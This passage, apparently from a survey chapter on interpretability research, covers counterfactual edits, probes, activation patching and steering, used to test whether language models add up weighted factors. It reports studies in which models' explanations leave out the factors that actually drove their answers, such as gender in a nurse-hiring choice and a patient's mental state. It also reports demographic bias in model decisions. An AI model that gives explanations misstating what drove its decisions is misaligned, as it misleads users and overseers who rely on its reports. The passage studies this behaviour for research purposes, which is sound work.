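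Larger differences in wording make the comparison even less clear. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in particular situations. One general question was whether people prioritise attractiveness over financial success when they choose partners. In the matching choice, the model was told that it was Peter and asked which of two women he liked. A model that answers these differently has not contradicted itself, because the first question is about people in general.

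Researchers could avoid some of this ambiguity by asking the model to predict its own choice after a specific change. "If both drugs had medium safety, which would you choose?" has a clearer meaning than a question about importance. They could then make the change in a new conversation and compare the model's prediction with its actual choice, without fitting a rule.

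## Testing weights by changing inputs and looking inside the model

Freedman and Toni removed a factor from a prompt and asked the model again, so they could see the factor's effect without relying on the rule they had fitted. Other researchers have applied the same idea to free text, such as patient histories and CVs, and to the network's internal states.

### Individual and average effects

In this work, a factor that a text expresses in words is usually called a *concept*. Let f(x) be a model's output for text x, such as the log-odds of an answer. The causal effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ in that text is

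individual effect = f(x with C = c′) − f(x with C = c)

The average effect is the mean of this difference over many texts. If f is a weighted sum, every term except the one for C cancels, and the individual effect is w × (c′ − c) in every text. The average effect then predicts each individual effect exactly. It doesn't if C interacts with another factor, as when noise lowered the score of an expensive flat more than that of a cheap one. Researchers can therefore test whether f is a weighted sum by making the same edit in many texts and checking whether the log-odds always change by the same amount.

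Researchers also have to decide what else may change when they change one factor. Suppose a busier street makes a flat one step noisier and, as a result, one step cheaper. With the original weights (−2.0 for price and −0.4 for noise), the extra noise lowers the score by 0.4 if the rent stays the same and raises it by 1.6 if the rent falls. Both are causal effects, but only the first matches the weight of noise.

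### Do explanations mention what matters?

When asked which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, GPT-3.5 chose candidate B, a woman, 74% of the time. When researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose B 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. The example comes from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which presents a general method for finding gaps between the factors a model cites and the factors that influence its answers.

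In their method, a second language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question and sorts them into categories such as behaviour and identity. It then rewrites the question, either changing one concept or removing the information about it. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The size of a concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers after and before the edit, averaged over the edits. For the nurses it would be

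0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42

This number is 0 if the answers don't change and is never negative, so it measures how much a concept affects the answers but not in which direction.

Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so the researchers fitted one *hierarchical* regression to all the questions together. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though possibly in different directions, and so pulls unusual estimates towards the rest of their category. The researchers also measured how often the explanations implied that each concept had influenced the answer. A model's *faithfulness* on a question is the correlation between this frequency and the estimated effect across the question's concepts. Because most questions have few concepts, the researchers estimated these correlations with a second hierarchical regression.

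The table gives average faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals, for 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. All three models have since been superseded.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

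The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions are more informative. In one medical question, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. The explanations almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

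One of the social questions described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, the rich man was checking the oven, and the models had to say who was "generally incompetent". Each cell gives the size of the effect, followed by the share of explanations that cited the concept.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
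|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| Wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-3.5 scores high even though it almost never mentioned wealth, which affected its answers nearly as much as what the men were doing. For Claude, the three effects are equal to two decimal places, which leaves almost no variation to correlate, so its score of 0.45 probably reflects the other questions more than this one.

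The men's wealth and actions also seem to interact in this example. All three models nearly always answered the original question by saying they couldn't tell. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. So what the men were doing seems to have affected GPT-4o's answers mainly when the question didn't mention wealth. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that discourages judgments about social groups. Editing one concept at a time gives the men's actions an effect of 0.03, which is correct for the original question but would poorly predict their effect in the version without wealth. Changing both concepts in the same question would measure the interaction directly.

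### Texts with known causes

A model that rewrites a question can change too much or too little, and nobody knows the correct rewrite to compare it with. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating its texts from explicit causal models. In its model for CVs, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. A program draws a value for every concept, an invented personality and a template, and GPT-4o uses them to write a personal statement of about 300 words.

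To change an applicant's gender, the program keeps all the random draws, recalculates everything that depends on gender, and has GPT-4o rewrite the statement at a temperature of zero. The researchers call the new text a *structural counterfactual*. Apart from any variation that remains in GPT-4o's writing at zero temperature, the difference between a model's outputs for the two texts is the effect of changing gender and everything that depends on it.

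They made about 1,000 such pairs for each of three tasks: screening CVs, diagnosing diseases from forum posts and predicting violence against nurses from interviews. They then tested eight methods of estimating concept effects on five models. The table shows four of the methods. A perfect estimate has an error of 0, and the last column shows how often a method correctly ordered the effects of two changes.

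| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text with the new level, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 69% |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erase the concept from the model's internal states (disease task only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Asking a language model to edit the text did about as well as ordering the effects at random, even though the instructions let the model change the concept's consequences too. Edits had scored best in an earlier benchmark, where people wrote the reference texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both make the smallest edit that seems natural, and that the earlier benchmark therefore rewarded imitating people's edits.

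This result means that changing one detail in a CV is a poor way to predict how a model will treat real applicants of another gender, whose CVs also differ in other ways. It doesn't invalidate the findings about the nurses or the bake sale, which concern what happens when one detail changes and the rest stays the same.

The benchmark also measured how strongly each model responds to a concept. In the CV task, changing an applicant's race, gender or age moved GPT-4o's probabilities by less than the true effect in the data, which the researchers think is due to safety training. But in the interviews with nurses, GPT-4o responded to race more than any other model did, and more than the data justified (0.72 compared with 0.48). The low figures for CVs also don't isolate a weight on gender, because changing gender also changed education and experience.

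### Evidence that a model identifies but doesn't use

A concept can fail to affect a model's decision because the model missed it or because the model noticed it and didn't act on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated these cases with 500 invented scenarios in which two sources disagree, for instance about where an object is. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. In separate conversations, the researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and which report they would accept. They then swapped the records and asked again.

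The table covers six of the models and the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show percentage-point changes in the share of choices. *Independence* means that reports came from separate observations rather than a single one.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
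| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but the effect of this information on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. A weight near zero therefore doesn't show that a model failed to recognize a factor.

The factor may have had some influence even if the swap changed no choices. The Qwen models always gave their most probable answer, so a swap that reduced an answer's log-odds from 6 to 2 would have left every choice the same. The probabilities of the answer tokens would show whether this happened.

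A strong factor can hide a weaker one in a similar way. When the researchers tested combinations of source records, evidence quality and evidence independence, better records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points, leaving at most about 6 points for independence to add on average. In a separate test, independence moved its choices by 42 points. An additive rule in log-odds with a very large weight on the sources' records could produce both results, so the difference doesn't prove that the factors interact.

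For the Qwen models, allowing interactions between factors hardly improved predictions of new choices. But most of these models barely responded to the records, so the other factors had little effect to modify. The models' weights also changed with the prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1 to 26 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a general principle for weighing them raised it to 64.

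### A sum of components is not a sum of factors

To find out whether a model registers a source's record while it is choosing, researchers have to look inside it. Current language models are *transformers*, networks that keep a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Each component of the network reads these lists and adds its output to them. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions, and *feed-forward blocks* process the information at a single position. After the last layer, the network rescales the list and compares it with a fixed list for each token. Leaving out some constants, the log-odds of answering A rather than B are

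(u_A − u_B) · (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_m) / r

where u_A and u_B are the fixed lists for the two answers, c₁ to c_m are everything the components have added, and r is the rescaling factor. For any one prompt, this is a sum with one contribution per component.

Each c is a non-linear function of the whole prompt, so the decision need not be a weighted sum of price, size and noise. Suppose one component contributes −2.0 × price + 0.8 × size, another −0.4 × noise, and a third −0.3 × price × noise. The score is the sum of the three contributions for every flat, but the effect of noise depends on the price. A component could also contribute a large number whenever the prices differ and nothing otherwise, as a lexicographic rule would require.

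Non-linear components can also produce an additive rule. If s is a weighted sum of factors, one component might output max(0, s) and another −max(0, −s). Neither output is additive in the factors, but their sum is always s.

The contributions are also hard to interpret one by one, because later components use the output of earlier ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, predicts which of two names comes next in a sentence. Removing eleven attention heads one at a time reduced the model's preference for the right name by a total of 0.67, but removing them together reduced it by 1.30. Some of the heads are backups that take over when others fail. The rescaling causes a further problem, since removing a component also changes r. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that this can give the measured effect of a removal on a token's score the wrong sign.

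### Weights in the answer and weights in the representation

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal states. *Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock, used probes to compare what models represent with what they answer when judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Laubrock studied six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns them into assistants.

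One set of texts was 300 short chat messages. Probes typically ranked an AI message as more AI-like than a human one in about 83% of pairs. Gemma 3 12B's answers after assistant training did so in only 28% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. To find out why, Laubrock coded 34 properties of each message, such as word length and the number of adjectives, and used them in three separate regressions to predict the true author, a model's answers and the probe's scores. The table shows how strongly the predicted answers correlated with the predictions of the true author, which is the matching term G in the lens model.

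| Model after assistant training | Matching of its answers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.61 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (after the first training stage) | −0.57 |
| OLMo 2 7B (after the first training stage) | +0.37 |

For the probes, the same figure was between 0.69 and 0.78 in every model. Most of the models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although in these messages they were more typical of the human writers, who were students. A regression on the models' answers would correctly report these backward weights, but it would be wrong to infer from them that the models contained no better information.

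The probes' good weights are much weaker evidence than they seem. Laubrock trained the probes on the true authors, so he expected their weights to match by construction. A classifier that used only word frequencies did better than the probes on these messages. The probes therefore show that the information was available inside the models, but not that the models had already combined it into a judgment.

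Swapping internal states between two versions of a model gives causal evidence. Laubrock did this for a simpler task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Before Apertus had any assistant training, probes could tell true from false perfectly, but the model's answers ranked a true statement above a false one in only about 27% of pairs. After the first stage of assistant training, its answers were perfect. Laubrock then took the earlier version and replaced its states halfway through the network with those of the trained version. Replacing the states at the positions after the statement repaired the answers completely, while replacing those of the statement had no effect.

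In this case, training changed how the model used information it already had. The distinction was less clear in OLMo 2, where the states of the statement in earlier layers carried up to 82% of the improvement. In some authorship tests, the effects of swapping different parts of the prompt separately didn't add up to the effect of swapping them all together.

### Steering a choice

Researchers can also change a single internal quantity while a model is deciding. In *steering*, they find a direction in the model's internal states that tracks some property and push the states along it. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) did this with a Qwen model that had to answer from one of two conflicting documents. Without steering, the model used the second document in 51.5% of cases. Steering in one direction raised this to 74.7%, steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%, and steering in a random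 direction hardly changed it.

A direction that tracks a preference does not always control the choice. *The Value Axis* (2026) trained models to prefer certain words and found that an internal measure of value usually ranked the preferred word higher afterwards. Raising that measure for the preferred word did not make the model choose it more often, but a different direction, which the study calls the boundary axis, did.

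*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) comes closer to testing a weighted sum. If a model gives each value, such as honesty or wellbeing, a single strength, then its trade-offs between some pairs of values should predict how to steer the others. The study used this idea to build steering directions for Qwen2.5-7B without data from the pair being tested. These directions moved the trade-offs by an average of 42.8 points on a judge's scale, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random ones. We would expect this if the pairs share a common scale, but some individual random directions also had large effects. The result also concerns which value the model favors, so it doesn't show how a model combines several factors of one option.

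*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examined a choice that explicitly involved two factors: points to be won and a stated amount of pain or pleasure. It located where the model's states contained whether the stated feeling was pain or pleasure and how intense it was, and where changing those states affected the choice. Finding both factors inside the model is necessary to show that it weighs them, but not sufficient, because a model that applies a threshold would also contain both.

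### What would show that a model adds up weighted factors?

Researchers could test for a weighted sum using the first flat example, in which flat A led by 0.4 in log-odds, with price contributing +2.0, size −0.8 and noise −0.8. Suppose they find separate internal representations of the three differences and replace the one for noise with its value from a prompt in which the flats are equally noisy. If the model adds up weighted factors, the log-odds should rise by 0.8. Doing the same for size should also add 0.8, and doing both should add 1.6. These changes should be the same for cheap and expensive flats, and should match the changes from editing size and noise in the prompt.

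The results would count against a weighted sum if the effect of replacing noise depended on the price, provided that the replacement had not also changed the representation of price. They would also count against a weighted sum if replacing size had no effect whenever the prices differed, as would happen under a lexicographic rule. This second test can distinguish a lexicographic rule from a weighted sum that picks the same flats, because under the sum, size still affects the log-odds when price determines the choice.

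Replacing a value is a better test than deleting a component, because backup components can make the effects of deletions look non-additive even if the factors normally add up. But a replacement can affect the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use, so the comparison with edited prompts matters. Failing to find separate representations of the factors would be weak evidence either way, because the network might store them in a form that simple probes can't read.

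These tests cover only part of the process when a model reasons in writing. The model might compare the flats' prices in one sentence and their sizes in the next, then base its answer on those sentences. Researchers would have to change the written comparisons as well as the internal states, and check whether the answer depends on all the comparisons or only the last one.
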